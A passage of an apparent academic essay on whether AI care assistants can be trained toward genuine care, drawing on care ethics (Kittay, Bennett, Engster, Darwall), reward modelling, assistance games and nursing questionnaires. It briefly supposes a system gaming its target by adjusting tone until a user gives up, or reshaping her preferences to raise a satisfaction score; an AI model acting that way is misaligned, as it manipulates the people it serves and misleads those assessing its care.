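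A child's gratitude may take decades. Suppose a father holds his screaming four-year-old still for her insulin every evening. Kittay says that parents in such moments think "they will thank me later", but that if they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care. Noddings criticises teachers for making the same promise. Kittay treats it as a prediction that can fail, and the words "not yet" allow for uptake twenty years later. Oddly, this means that the injections were care, or became care, if the girl grows up and thanks her father, but were never care if she dies in an accident at ten, even though he did nothing differently. Late gratitude can also have bad sources, as when a grown man is thankful for the beatings that he thinks toughened him.

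The last case is a person who has learned to expect little. A nursing-home resident might get one bath a week and thank the staff warmly because her last home was worse. Philosophers call a preference that has shrunk to fit someone's circumstances an adaptive preference. The resident sincerely takes up the care, even though it is poor. Kittay's theory can still count the care as inadequate, because uptake is only one of its requirements. *Different approach to medical decision-making in difficult circumstances* (Butchart, Krumenacker and Baig, 2021) applies the theory to rationing during the Covid-19 pandemic and lists three requirements: the carer intends to care out of concern for the person, the person actively takes up the care, and the person benefits. The resident's care falls short on the third.

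That answer works, but it depends on a judgment about benefit that the resident may not share. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* argues against assessing such preferences in isolation, and considers how a person's outlook and the world she lives in shaped each other long before she met a clinician. A carer who looked into this might learn that the resident has never lived anywhere with her own bath, and could then understand her gratitude without having to treat it as a judgment of the home's quality.

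### Bennett's objections and degrees of care

Bennett thinks the comparison with medicine fails. Saying that someone is caring for a patient is like saying that a doctor is treating her, so "care" is a task word. Even "cure" doesn't require recognition, since patients can recover without knowing that anyone treated them, as the man with pneumonia did. Care also usually has no finishing point, unlike an achievement. The doctor's treatment is complete once the infection is cured, but a carer who has given the widow supper keeps watching for what she may need next.

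Another objection is that the signs of recognition are too vague. Noddings accepts overt thanks, growing activity, personal delight or a general glow of wellbeing. Bennett doubts that this list rules anything out. A pupil may be flourishing because of a different teacher, or because she has fallen in love, so a carer who relies on these signs can't tell which of her actions to repeat. Something can be necessary for care and still be hard to detect, so the objection weakens the recognition claim more as guidance than as a definition, though this distinction makes little difference to anyone who has to measure care.

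Bennett's most important objection is that the claim treats care and good care as the same thing. People ordinarily speak of better and worse care, and a clumsy carer still cares for someone. Neither would make sense if care had to succeed completely to count as care. Kittay denies that she is stipulating a new meaning and appeals to an intuition that she thinks most people share. Bennett replies that this intuition comes from the plant example and doesn't apply to people, so Kittay's definition is still a stipulation.

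Kittay and Bennett disagree partly about a word. Kittay already uses capitals to distinguish full care from everyday care, so she could let Bennett use the everyday word for what the clumsy carer does. They would still disagree about a carer whose client refuses everything. Kittay allows that people may praise such a carer for altruism or heroism, but not as a carer. In *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*, Kittay (2016) calls the carer's failure bad moral luck and doesn't accuse her of irresponsibility. Bennett would say that the carer has cared, though perhaps not in the best way, and would want to discuss how she might do it better.

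Bennett proposes instead that care comes in degrees. Actions that meet some threshold count as care, and above it lie good care and optimal care. He prefers "optimal" to "ideal" because it means the best outcome possible in the circumstances, without implying a perfect essence that carers fall short of. He thinks the threshold is easier to find in nursing than in parenthood. He leaves open how anyone would assess the degrees, and whether they should try. His account therefore allows a developer to use a graded score but doesn't provide a scale for one.

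Bennett also argues that Joan Tronto doesn't hold the recognition claim, although Kittay cites Tronto's care-receiving phase in support of her own view. On Bennett's reading, the response in that phase helps people find out whether a need has been met, how well, and whether new needs have appeared. Tronto says that other people in the setting can make this judgment when the recipient can't. She judges good care by how well the phases fit together, and no single phase can rule it out. Bennett seems right. In Tronto's account, the widow's irritation would be a reason to look again at the visit, but wouldn't show that the visit contained no care.

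### Engster's objection and an objective standard

Bennett leaves open whether acceptance is what makes care good. Daniel Engster criticizes that weaker view in *Does Care Need Completing?* (*Hypatia*, 2026). He takes Kittay to mean that good care requires the recipient to endorse, explicitly or implicitly, the benefits the caregiver provides, which would make good care non-paternalistic by definition. He argues that her standard doesn't reliably separate good care from bad or effectively protect people from paternalistic abuse.

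The cases above suggest how both failures could happen. The nursing-home resident endorses poor care, and the widow rejects what may have been good care. A definition that requires endorsement also doesn't protect patients from a carer who sincerely expects them to endorse the care later. An overbearing matron is as sure of future thanks as the father with the insulin. If implicit endorsement counts, she can also read it into a patient's silence. The patient can say that it wasn't care only after she has acted.

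Engster instead proposes an objective standard based on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of welfare. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall's (2002) "rational care theory of welfare" holds that what is good for a person is what one should want for her insofar as one cares for her. The theory defines a person's good from the standpoint of anyone who cares about her, which may include herself, rather than by her own preferences.

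Darwall separates a person's good from what she values mainly because people can value things other than their own good. Parents, for example, make sacrifices for children who will benefit only after the parents are dead. If a person's good were whatever she valued, she could not knowingly sacrifice it for something she valued more. In another of his examples, a depressed man prefers to stay at home and sleep. He agrees that going out with friends would be better for him but asks why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. Someone who empathises with him imagines how worthless he feels, while someone who sympathises, in Darwall's sense, sees him as a person who matters and wants the evening out for him. The widow could be in the same state and sincerely decline company that would do her good.

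The definition can look circular, because wanting what is good for someone seems to be part of caring about her. Darwall answers that care is a real psychological state, which people can identify without defining it. Care explains, for instance, why someone feels sad on a friend's behalf and not merely frustrated that a wish has gone unfulfilled. Critics reply that nobody can imagine caring for a person while having no interest in how her life goes, so caring seems to require a prior notion of her good.

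Even if Darwall's definition is not circular, it leaves open what welfare consists of. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold twelve. Two friends could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. For Darwall, they disagree about what someone who cared for him should want for him. A developer could ask a judge model what a person who cares about this woman should want for her tonight. But the answer would depend mostly on how the model interprets "care" and "should", so this target would rely on imitation as much as any rubric does.

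Rational care also doesn't rule out paternalism by itself. Darwall describes a toddler who doesn't want his broccoli. His reluctance matters to his parents only as evidence of what is good for him, such as how miserable eating it would make him. Once he grows into a competent agent, his wishes matter in themselves, and a parent who still considers only his good is being paternalistic. Darwall attributes this change to respect, which he distinguishes from care. Engster accordingly adds respect to the standard, along with attentiveness and responsiveness. In the home-visit case, the carer would want the widow to eat because she cares about her, but respect would lead her to leave the decision to the widow. The soup can be good for the widow without her endorsing it, but her view still limits what the carer may do to her.

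### What Kittay could reply

Kittay could reply by asking who will apply the objective standard. In the widow's case it will be the carer, a manager or a company, and what one should want for her will become what they think one should want. Disabled people have long experience of this. Wilson, in *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter*, stresses that Kittay doesn't presume to know what it is like to be Sesha, and wishes other philosophers were as cautious about the lives of people with cognitive disabilities. On the Careful Thinking podcast, Kittay says that Sesha has a good life because she can find joy, above all in music. A well-meaning stranger with a list of what makes life go well might miss that. This reply shows that people will misapply an objective standard, but not that no such standard exists.

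Kittay could also reply that Engster, in the objection about good and bad care, mistakenly treats uptake as sufficient. On her three criteria, care that the resident accepts but doesn't benefit from isn't full care. But she then needs her own account of benefit. Butchart and colleagues quote her as requiring attention to a person's "genuine needs and legitimate wants", and "genuine" and "legitimate" already go beyond what the person happens to endorse. Kittay and Engster may therefore be closer than they appear. Both need a standard of benefit that the recipient can be mistaken about, and they differ over whether the recipient can also veto the care.

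Kittay could use the distinction in *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) between two kinds of paternalist. One thinks a person is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self. The other judges her by a standard from outside it. Kittay's test would exclude the external kind, because the carer has to hope for an endorsement that the widow herself could give. But a carer can easily invent an ideal self for someone else. "She'd want me to, if she were thinking straight" appeals to a standard within the widow's outlook, and people have used similar claims to justify a great deal.

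### Three roles for uptake

In these arguments, acceptance by the person cared for might be what makes an action count as care, evidence that care has gone well, or a signal for correction. Each role would lead a developer to a different training target.

If uptake makes an action care, the target has to include the widow's own acceptance. Even a panel of expert nurses couldn't stand in for her, and nobody could give the visit a final score that evening, because she might accept it later. Her acceptance can also differ from every outward sign of it, as the polite patient shows, so a system that used her reactions as a reward would be learning from a proxy. The developer wouldn't have to maximise acceptance, because it is a condition under Kittay's three criteria, and a more effusive thank-you doesn't turn the same visit into more care.

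The claim that care must be accepted is most plausible where the benefit is an experience. Reassurance that leaves the widow as worried as before hasn't reassured her, and company she only puts up with doesn't make her less lonely. Soup, however, nourishes her whatever she thinks of the person who heated it. Kittay's fourth step therefore looks right about comfort and company but wrong about soup and antibiotics. A training target for a whole visit would need to treat these two kinds of benefit differently.

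If the widow's acceptance is only evidence of care, the developer has to specify the target separately, for example as whether the carer met her needs. Her reaction then counts alongside her weight, the state of her fridge and what her daughter reports. The developer can discount a reaction that is likely to mislead, as with the resident who expects little. Tronto's view, as Bennett reads it, fits this approach. The danger is that whoever decides how much reactions count can discount them almost entirely. A model might learn from accurate data that confused patients often object to treatment that helps them, and then override a patient who is right to object.

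When uptake is used as a signal for correction, it matters because of what the carer does next. Kittay describes a skilful caregiver as someone who shifts when one approach fails, and Noddings wants carers to use each response in their next moment of attention. As with Mol's tinkering, a developer would have to score a series of visits, here by whether the system looked for the widow's response, noticed when it was bad, and changed something that mattered to her. Her irritation would be as useful for this as her thanks. This target is easier to specify than the others because it mostly concerns conduct that can be recorded, and nobody has to decide whether Tuesday's visit was care. But a system could meet this target by adjusting its tone until the widow stopped objecting, and she might stop because she had given up. To find out whether she had, someone would have to check whether she was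 eating, and ask her about the visits when the system wasn't listening.

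## How predicting preferences differs from caring

Training from human comparisons usually starts from other people's choices rather than the widow's reaction. Suppose a developer shows 100 raters her message and two possible responses. In response A, the carer leaves as she asks. In response B, the carer sits down and asks about lunch. Seventy-three raters prefer A.

### From a count to a reward

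Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each reply a reward, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend on how far A's reward exceeds B's:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is one half. Solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 1 and 0 fit the count as well as 51 and 50. Gaps also add up, so the developer doesn't have to ask raters about every pair. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer B to reply C, in which the carer rings the daughter. B then leads C by about 0.4, so A should lead C by about 1.4, and the formula predicts that 80 raters in 100 would choose A over C.

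The formula belongs to a family of models called Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. In these models, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward is β multiplied by U. A reward gap of 1.0 could therefore mean that the raters thought leaving was much better but clicked carelessly, or that they thought it slightly better and chose with care.

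The same count can also come from different groups. All 100 raters may have been torn but leaning towards A, or 27 of them may have been community nurses who felt certain about B. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* adds that the question "which response is better?" mixes accuracy, tone, safety and much else, in proportions that vary with the situation. One rater may have chosen A because it was polite and another because it respected the widow's independence. They might disagree if they learned about the fridge, but the reward doesn't record their reasons.

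 *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no finite set of rules or examples could specify such a preference completely.

Training then makes the model give the widow A almost every time, even though 27 of the 100 raters would have asked about lunch. A model that simply maximises reward will always choose A. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour, but the model may still rarely choose B. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward gap of 1.0 multiplies the model's earlier odds of giving A rather than B by exp(10), or about 22,000, if training fully optimises this objective.

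### Manager, teacher, focus group

Christian describes the history of these methods as a series of relationships between people and machines. With a hand-written reward, the person is a superior who sets incentives and the machine is a subordinate who follows them. Parents use incentives too, usually as a short-term tactic within some larger aim, but in that case the carer sets them. The kitchen assistant is supposed to be the carer, yet it follows incentives that someone else sets.

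In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's aim from their behaviour by working out how likely that behaviour would be under each of several possible reward functions. Christian compares this with the psychologist Felix Warneken's work on eighteen-month-olds, who spontaneously help an adult who is reaching for something or has their hands full. The machine has to treat the aim as the person's, so when it sees someone reach for a cup of coffee, it should pass them the cup rather than get coffee for itself.

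The method falls short when behaviour is a poor guide. A frail person can't demonstrate a walk that she can no longer manage. A compulsive gambler demonstrates gambling, and a machine that adopted his apparent goal would help him gamble more. The widow's untouched meals could mean that she doesn't want to eat, or that she doesn't want to sit at that table alone. More observations may not settle such questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to frustrate her own preferences. A developer has to add an assumption about how people go wrong.

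When third parties make the comparisons, a focus group takes the teacher's place. Developers can then build in refusals, and Christian notes that chatbots decline to help with bombs or fraud because other people's preferences count. But a carer sometimes refuses a person for that person's own sake. The focus group also consists mostly of strangers to the person being helped, so the history doesn't lead steadily towards care.

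### The preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentism" for a cluster of four claims that most alignment methods assume in part:

- People's behaviour is well described as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
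- An AI system is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- It is aligned with many people if it maximises the satisfaction of their preferences added together.

Critics of the first claim point to the many systematic ways in which people's behaviour departs from it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, mentions two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Using a single number to represent what someone wants also requires that people can always trade one value against another. The widow may want both to be left in peace and not to be alone tonight, without being able to say how much of one she would give up for the other. A preference also ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking. If she sent the carer away because she was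 ashamed of the kitchen, tidying it might change her mind, but if she was tired, it wouldn't.

They argue that the second claim fails because someone who can't rank two options isn't necessarily irrational. Expected utility theory also explains how to pursue preferences, but not which ones are worth having. Against the last two claims, they argue that preferences change, depend on context and other people, and may be unacceptable, so neither one person's preferences nor the sum of everyone's is a stable target.

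Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that preferentists misdescribe their own practice. The 100 raters are judging how well a reply meets some standard, such as helpfulness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves, since none of them will spend the evening in that kitchen. The real target is therefore the standard, and the raters' choices are data about it. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which stays uncertain about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and lets the person's values change without manipulating them.

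The Bradley-Terry formula works on any paired judgment, so it can also be applied to judgments about care. A developer could show the same raters the fridge, ask which reply is better care, and perhaps find that 73 choose B. Much of the difference between predicting preferences and caring therefore depends on what the developer asks, whom they ask, and what information the raters have, although the model would still be learning from examples.

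### Richer targets

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training target should represent values more fully, because preference data treat an addiction, a passing fad and a deep commitment alike. Free text, such as a list of principles, has a similar weakness, because people can put slogans into it. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold.

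One example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues for interviewing people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to find out what people would pay attention to as they chose their words, rather than to record a verdict or a label like "pro-life". For the widow, someone might attend to whether she seems relieved or let down when the carer reaches for her coat. That is much closer to attentiveness than a reward of 1.0 is, but the carer, or the model, still has to interpret the widow's face correctly. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

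Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that relational obligations are not preferences. A preference is what a user would choose if asked, while a system's design can create an obligation that nobody chose. They cite Replika, a companion app that remembers users and mirrors their emotions. In February 2023 its maker removed romantic features without notice, following an order from an Italian regulator. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts on a forum for its users. Raters comparing single messages couldn't have discovered that the company owed its users a warning. Similarly, every reply the kitchen assistant gives the widow over six months might score well, and the company could still wrong her by switching it off overnight.

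Pasandi and Pasandi conclude that preference optimisation can't represent relational ethics. Mathematically, this is too strong, since a utility function can cover a long sequence of events and raters could compare two whole winters instead of two replies. But their distinction still holds. If the company has led the widow to rely on the assistant, it owes her notice even if most raters wouldn't mind going without. In practice, it is hard to know when such a duty begins, and Pasandi and Pasandi acknowledge they have no validated way to measure how deep a relationship has become.

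### Where preferences and care come apart

If the prompt mentions the fridge, raters can reward a reply that responds to it. Comparisons can therefore teach a model to respond to an unstated need, provided somebody notices the need first, as the person who wrote the prompt did here. A model might learn to look for such clues itself, but only if the training rewards looking. The advisor models in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* often gave way to a caregiver's wishes, and often went ahead without asking about the patient's own.

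A reward model fitted to many raters also reflects their combined preferences rather than the widow's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this kind of fitting amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its place in everyone's rankings. Voting makes sense when a group needs a common policy, but no group has to agree on the widow's supper. A developer could instead fit a reward model to her own choices, though most of them would date from when her husband was alive. A carer who knew her then would have to ask what had changed, and a personal model would need some way to detect when its predictions were no longer accurate.

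Caring for the widow may also change what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe four layers of preference: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The widow might want to go to bed, intend to keep her strength up, think of herself as someone who doesn't need looking after, and value company. Kanwal and Tran also collect evidence that people form preferences while answering questions about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. "Shall I leave you in peace?" and "Shall I put the kettle on?" might likewise give the widow different wishes, neither of which she had before.

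A good carer uses this to help the widow, over some weeks, look forward to supper again. But a system rewarded for satisfying preferences can also make her easier to satisfy, for instance by persuading her that she never liked cooking. The score could rise just as much either way. Kanwal and Tran would judge the influence by whether the person endorses the change on reflection, whether it rests on good information and whether anyone manipulated her. Those criteria are hard to apply, but they concern how she came to want something, which a satisfaction score does not measure.

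The last contrast is between satisfying people and helping them become more able. Christian discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a Machine meets people's needs at the press of a button and they lose the ability to look after one another. Christian concludes that true care includes empowering people to care for each other and to stop needing care. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse similarly distinguishes catering from caring. Catering systems give people what they ask for, or what their past choices suggest. Rousse wants designers to support four skills instead: being open to what matters, putting a concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises.

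An assistant that catered to the widow might order soup and send her daughter a cheerful message saying all is well. One based on Rousse's ideas might help her work out what she wants to tell her daughter, then let her say it herself. But Rousse is mainly concerned with keeping people capable of caring, and calls caring in this sense morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too. Making someone more capable isn't always a sensible aim either. Christian concedes that hospice care can't quite have this aim, and ordering soup for the widow isn't a failure of care if she can't stand at a stove.

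*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) proposes a more modest standard, that relationships with assistants should preserve people's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. A developer could partly check this by finding out how the widow manages on a weekend when the assistant is off. Her satisfaction score could be high whether she managed well or badly.

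### What a preferentist can reply

Few preferentists would defend satisfying whatever people happen to choose. Li contrasts revealed preferences, which show in people's actual choices, with ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. If the widow knew that missing meals was making her dizzy, she might want the carer to stay. Appealing to ideal preferences deals well with many unstated needs. However, Edelman and colleagues object that somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that preferences alone can't settle it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes in preference, such as those that follow from drift or from adopting a new way of life, don't leave a person better informed. Kittay's objection also still applies, because a well-informed widow's hypothetical agreement doesn't count as uptake by the real widow.

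A developer could use retrospective preferences instead. Christian mentions the Time Well Spent movement of 2016, which urged social media companies to serve what users were glad of afterwards rather than what they wanted on impulse. That standard would count against a late-night binge that people regret in the morning. But it has the same weakness as the father's hope that his daughter will thank him later, since people can be grateful for bad reasons. A system that talks to the widow every day for months also influences the person who will judge it.

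Higher-order preferences are about which desires a person wants to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt popularised the idea, and Rousse connects it with what people love and the kind of person they hope to be. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences as a target and favours what people aspire to on reflection. Targeting higher-order preferences answers the charge that preferentism serves only impulses. But the widow may wish she needed nobody, and a system that served this wish would help her stop wanting company. If she learned to want this during fifty years of putting other people first, care ethicists have reason to distrust the wish, even if she holds it sincerely.

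Assistance games address more of the care ethicists' complaints. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine starts with a range of possibilities and revises their probabilities as it observes her. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) calls this an important departure from naive obedience.

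Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to the widow wanting to be alone and a 40 per cent probability to her wanting company but not asking for it. Leaving is worth 1 if she wants to be alone and −2 if she wants company. Staying is worth −1 if she wants to be alone and 2 if she wants company. Leaving then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and staying has an expected value of 0.2. Suppose the machine can also ask her, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.2. If she answers truthfully and the machine does what she wants, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

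Now suppose she is polite, and when she wants company she admits it only half the time. Asking is still the best choice, but its value falls to 0.4. When she says "no, you go", the machine should raise its estimate that she wants to be alone to 75 per cent and leave, though it will be wrong one time in four. A machine with a better model of her politeness might also look at the fridge.

This is much like attentiveness and responsiveness in conduct. The machine asks, watches and revises its plan, and because its payoff is the same as hers, the game even has a counterpart to Noddings's motivational displacement. Three objections remain. The machine can consider only the possibilities its designers allowed for, which may not include "she can't face his empty chair". It has a reason to ask only while the answer might change what it does, whereas a carer may ask because the widow would like to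 be asked. And the basic game assumes that what she wants is already settled, which Rousse and Kanwal and Tran deny. A designer could let her preferences change during the game, but would then have to decide which changes the machine may encourage.

### The charge of paternalism

Preferentists can also object that every departure from what the widow says gives somebody else more power over her. Christian lists possible grounds for denying a person's apparent wants, including the carer's own goals, the person's future self, her "higher" purposes and her objective wellbeing, and a bully could use any of them. Doubts about how a preference formed can be abused in the same way, since someone can dismiss almost any wish she expresses by saying that an unequal society taught it to her. She can correct a carer who guesses wrongly what she wants, but her word may count for little against a carer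 who claims to know what she needs. The risk is greater with a widely used model, because one mistaken idea of what widows need could affect thousands of them.

Edelman and colleagues reply that thick models specify the form of values and leave their content open, which should prevent a developer from imposing a single view of the good life. But someone still has to decide whether the widow's nightly sherry reflects something she values or an addiction, and the system will treat her quite differently depending on the answer.

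Care ethicists have a better reply, which separates what a carer should notice from what a carer may do. The full fridge is a reason to ask about lunch, but the widow can still refuse to discuss it. This is enough on most evenings, but when she is confused or in danger, care ethicists also have to say when a carer may override her. Preferentists who appeal to informed preferences face the same question, because they too would sometimes act against what she says. Preferentists who rely on the 73 raters avoid the question only by letting strangers decide before the visit that nobody will ask her about lunch.

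## What patients and nurses count as good care, and how questionnaires measure it

Raters who compare two replies judge care that somebody else will receive. Nursing researchers more often ask the people who received the care, and they have become good at turning the answers into stable scores. If one of those scores tracks good care, a developer could use it as a training target that comes from people like the widow instead of from strangers.

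### Building the Sinclair Compassion Questionnaire

Shane Sinclair, who studies compassion at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues interviewed patients with advanced cancer about what compassion meant to them. From the answers, they defined it as a virtuous response that addresses a person's suffering and needs through understanding and action. Compassion is narrower than care, since a nurse can give the right tablets without it. The team then wrote 109 statements that a patient might agree or disagree with.

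Sinclair, Jaggi and colleagues (2020), in *Initial validation of a patient-reported measure of compassion*, describe how they shortened the list. Experts and nine patient advisers rated the relevance of each statement. On average, 72 per cent of the experts and 80 per cent of the patients rated a statement quite or highly relevant. After the team cut and reworded statements, these shares rose to 84 and 86 per cent. Sixteen other patients then went through the remaining statements, thinking aloud so that the researchers could hear what each one meant to them, and 54 statements were left after this step.

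The experts also objected to the answer scale. In the draft, patients rated how often something happened, from "never" to "always". The experts pointed out that a patient on a well-staffed ward might see many kind acts in a week without experiencing any of them as compassionate. The team decided that counting compassionate acts would not measure compassion, so they switched to a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

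Sinclair, Hack and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a patient-reported measure of compassion in healthcare*, tested the 54 statements on 303 patients with life-limiting illnesses. They dropped five statements because patients' answers were unstable, and eleven because they nearly repeated another, such as "genuine interest" beside "genuine concern". They then used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. They found one factor, which accounted for about 57 per cent of the variation in answers to the remaining 38 statements. The final questionnaire has the 15 statements most closely tied to that factor, with at least two for each of the five domains in the team's theory. A further 330 patients answered this version.

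| Domain | What patients rate their carers on | Average in the second group (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous response | Being attentive; being sincere | 4.21; 4.25 |
| Seeking to understand | Seeing me as a person; really understanding my needs | 4.21; 3.98 |
| Relational communication | Making me feel cared for; genuine concern; communicating sensitively; being supportive; speaking with kindness; behaving in a caring way; seeing things from my perspective | 3.95 (perspective) to 4.31 (kindness, feeling cared for) |
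| Relational space | A good relationship; a warm presence | 4.31; 4.21 |
| Attending to needs | Providing comfort; providing care gently | 4.19; 4.23 |

The domains come from the theory, but the patients' answers showed only one factor: patients who rated their nurses highly for kindness usually rated them highly for understanding too. Factor analysis can't show whether nurses who are good at one are also good at the other, or whether patients who like their nurses rate them highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

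The two statements with the lowest average scores are about understanding the patient's needs and seeing things from her perspective. These two come closest to what care ethicists mean by attentiveness. The overall score is a plain average of all 15 statements, so it can hide a failure of attentiveness. If the widow strongly agreed with the other 13 statements and disagreed with these two, her carer would still score (13 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 15 = 4.6 out of 5. Few patients probably answer like that at present, because the answers are so closely correlated.

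### What reliability and validity mean here

Researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far the items measure the same thing. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Sinclair questionnaire has a very high alpha of 0.96. With 15 items, this implies an average correlation between items of about 0.62. Five items correlated just as strongly would have an alpha of only 0.89, so part of the 0.96 comes from asking 15 questions, several of which are close in meaning. For example, it would be hard to give different answers to "spoke with kindness" and "behaved in a caring way".

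Test-retest reliability shows whether people give the same answers when asked again. For the 15 items it ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures are good, but they come from 65 patients who answered again within 24 hours, when many could remember their first answers. Sinclair and colleagues had also used the same 65 patients to remove the least stable items, which inflates the figures for the items they kept.

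A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so validity has to be tested separately. The second group also filled in an older compassion scale and a general questionnaire on patient experience. As Sinclair and colleagues expected, scores on their own scale correlated more strongly with the older compassion scale (0.75) than with the general questionnaire (0.60). This supports the claim that they had measured compassion and not just satisfaction. The support is limited because the same patients answered all the questionnaires in one sitting of about twenty minutes, most with a research assistant's help.

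Chen, Yee and colleagues (2024), in *The Validation of the Sinclair Compassion Questionnaire (SCQ) and SCQ Short Form*, again found a single factor among 272 patients in Nevada, although the one-factor model fitted imperfectly by one standard measure. Nobody in these studies was quite in the widow's position. Sinclair's team asked patients about the past seven days and left home-care patients out of the second group because many had seen no carer in person that week. They also excluded people with cognitive impairment, whose care has to be assessed in other ways.

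### Who ranks what highest

The Caring Behaviors Inventory is older and covers more than compassion. Zane Robinson Wolf and colleagues based it on the work of the nursing theorist Jean Watson, who describes caring as a moral ideal in which a nurse responds to another person as a unique individual and perceives what they feel. *Caring Behaviors Inventory-24* (Azimi Khaletabad, Radfar and colleagues, 2023) traces its history from a 42-item version to a 24-item one. The 24 items cover assurance, knowledge and skill, respectfulness, and connectedness. A 16-item version also exists. Both patients and nurses can fill in the inventory, so researchers can compare their answers.

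The questionnaire's items mix two kinds of caring. Instrumental caring is technical work, such as giving medicines on time and relieving symptoms. Expressive caring is emotional support, such as listening and spending time with someone.

Shortening or translating a scale can change what it measures. When Azimi Khaletabad and colleagues translated the 24-item version into Persian and tested it on 300 nurses and 300 patients in Iran, they removed an item about meeting the patient's stated and unstated needs because answers to it didn't correlate well with answers to the others in its group. That was a good statistical reason to remove it, but Tronto and Noddings think care starts with noticing unstated needs. The item might have failed to fit because it was badly translated, or because a nurse can be respectful all day without noticing that a patient isn't eating.

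Alikari, Gerogianni and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Caring Behaviors among Patients and Nurses*, gave the 16-item version to 310 patients and 329 nurses in six Greek hospitals. The overall averages were close, at about 79 and 80 out of 96, but the two groups ranked the items differently.

| Item | Patients' rank | Nurses' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating professional knowledge and skill | 1 | 7 |
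| Treating information confidentially | 2 | 1 |
| Giving treatments and medicines on time | 3 | 3 |
| Listening attentively | 6 | 4 |
| Being empathetic | 12 | 5 |
| Returning to the patient voluntarily | 14 | 16 |
| Treating the patient as an individual | 15 | 2 |
| Including the patient in planning care | 16 | 11 |

Alikari and colleagues conclude that patients value knowledge, skill and safety most, while nurses value respect, privacy and dignity. Other studies they cite partly support this. Patients in an emergency department, for example, ranked clinical competence first but the preservation of their individuality second. It makes sense that patients care so much about competence, since someone with a needle in her arm needs the nurse's skill more urgently than his warmth.

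The Greek ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the data probably contain a mistake. Patients ranked skill first, with an average of 5.45 on a scale from 1 to 6 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.62. Answers with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 1.6. A single "66" typed in place of a "6" would explain the error, and correcting it would lower the average to about 5.25 and put skill third, still near the top. Several other entries have the same fault, but the figures for treating the patient as an individual and the patients' low score for being included in planning look sound.

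A larger difficulty is that people answered on a scale from "never" to "always". Alikari and colleagues take high scores to mean that a behaviour is important, but a patient who follows the wording reports how often it happened. On that reading, the patients' lowest score means they reported that nurses included them in planning their treatment less often than they did anything else on the list, not that they cared about it least. The widest gap in the study is then also a difference in reported frequency, since nurses said they nearly always treat patients as individuals (5.32) and patients said this happened a good deal less often (4.55).

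When Sinclair's team asked 303 patients directly how important each of its statements was, "attentive" scored highest. But the averages for the final 15 statements ranged only from 4.08 to 4.30 out of 5, and hardly any of them concern technical skill. A developer couldn't learn from either study how the widow would weigh a kind assistant that gets her tablets wrong against a brusque one that gets them right.

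### Carers' ratings of themselves

If nurses think they treat people as individuals more often than patients notice, carers may be poor judges of their own care. Researchers have tested this most directly with doctors' empathy, often using the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy), a ten-item questionnaire that patients fill in after an appointment. Its developers drew on earlier research and long interviews with patients to capture what patients expect from a consultation.

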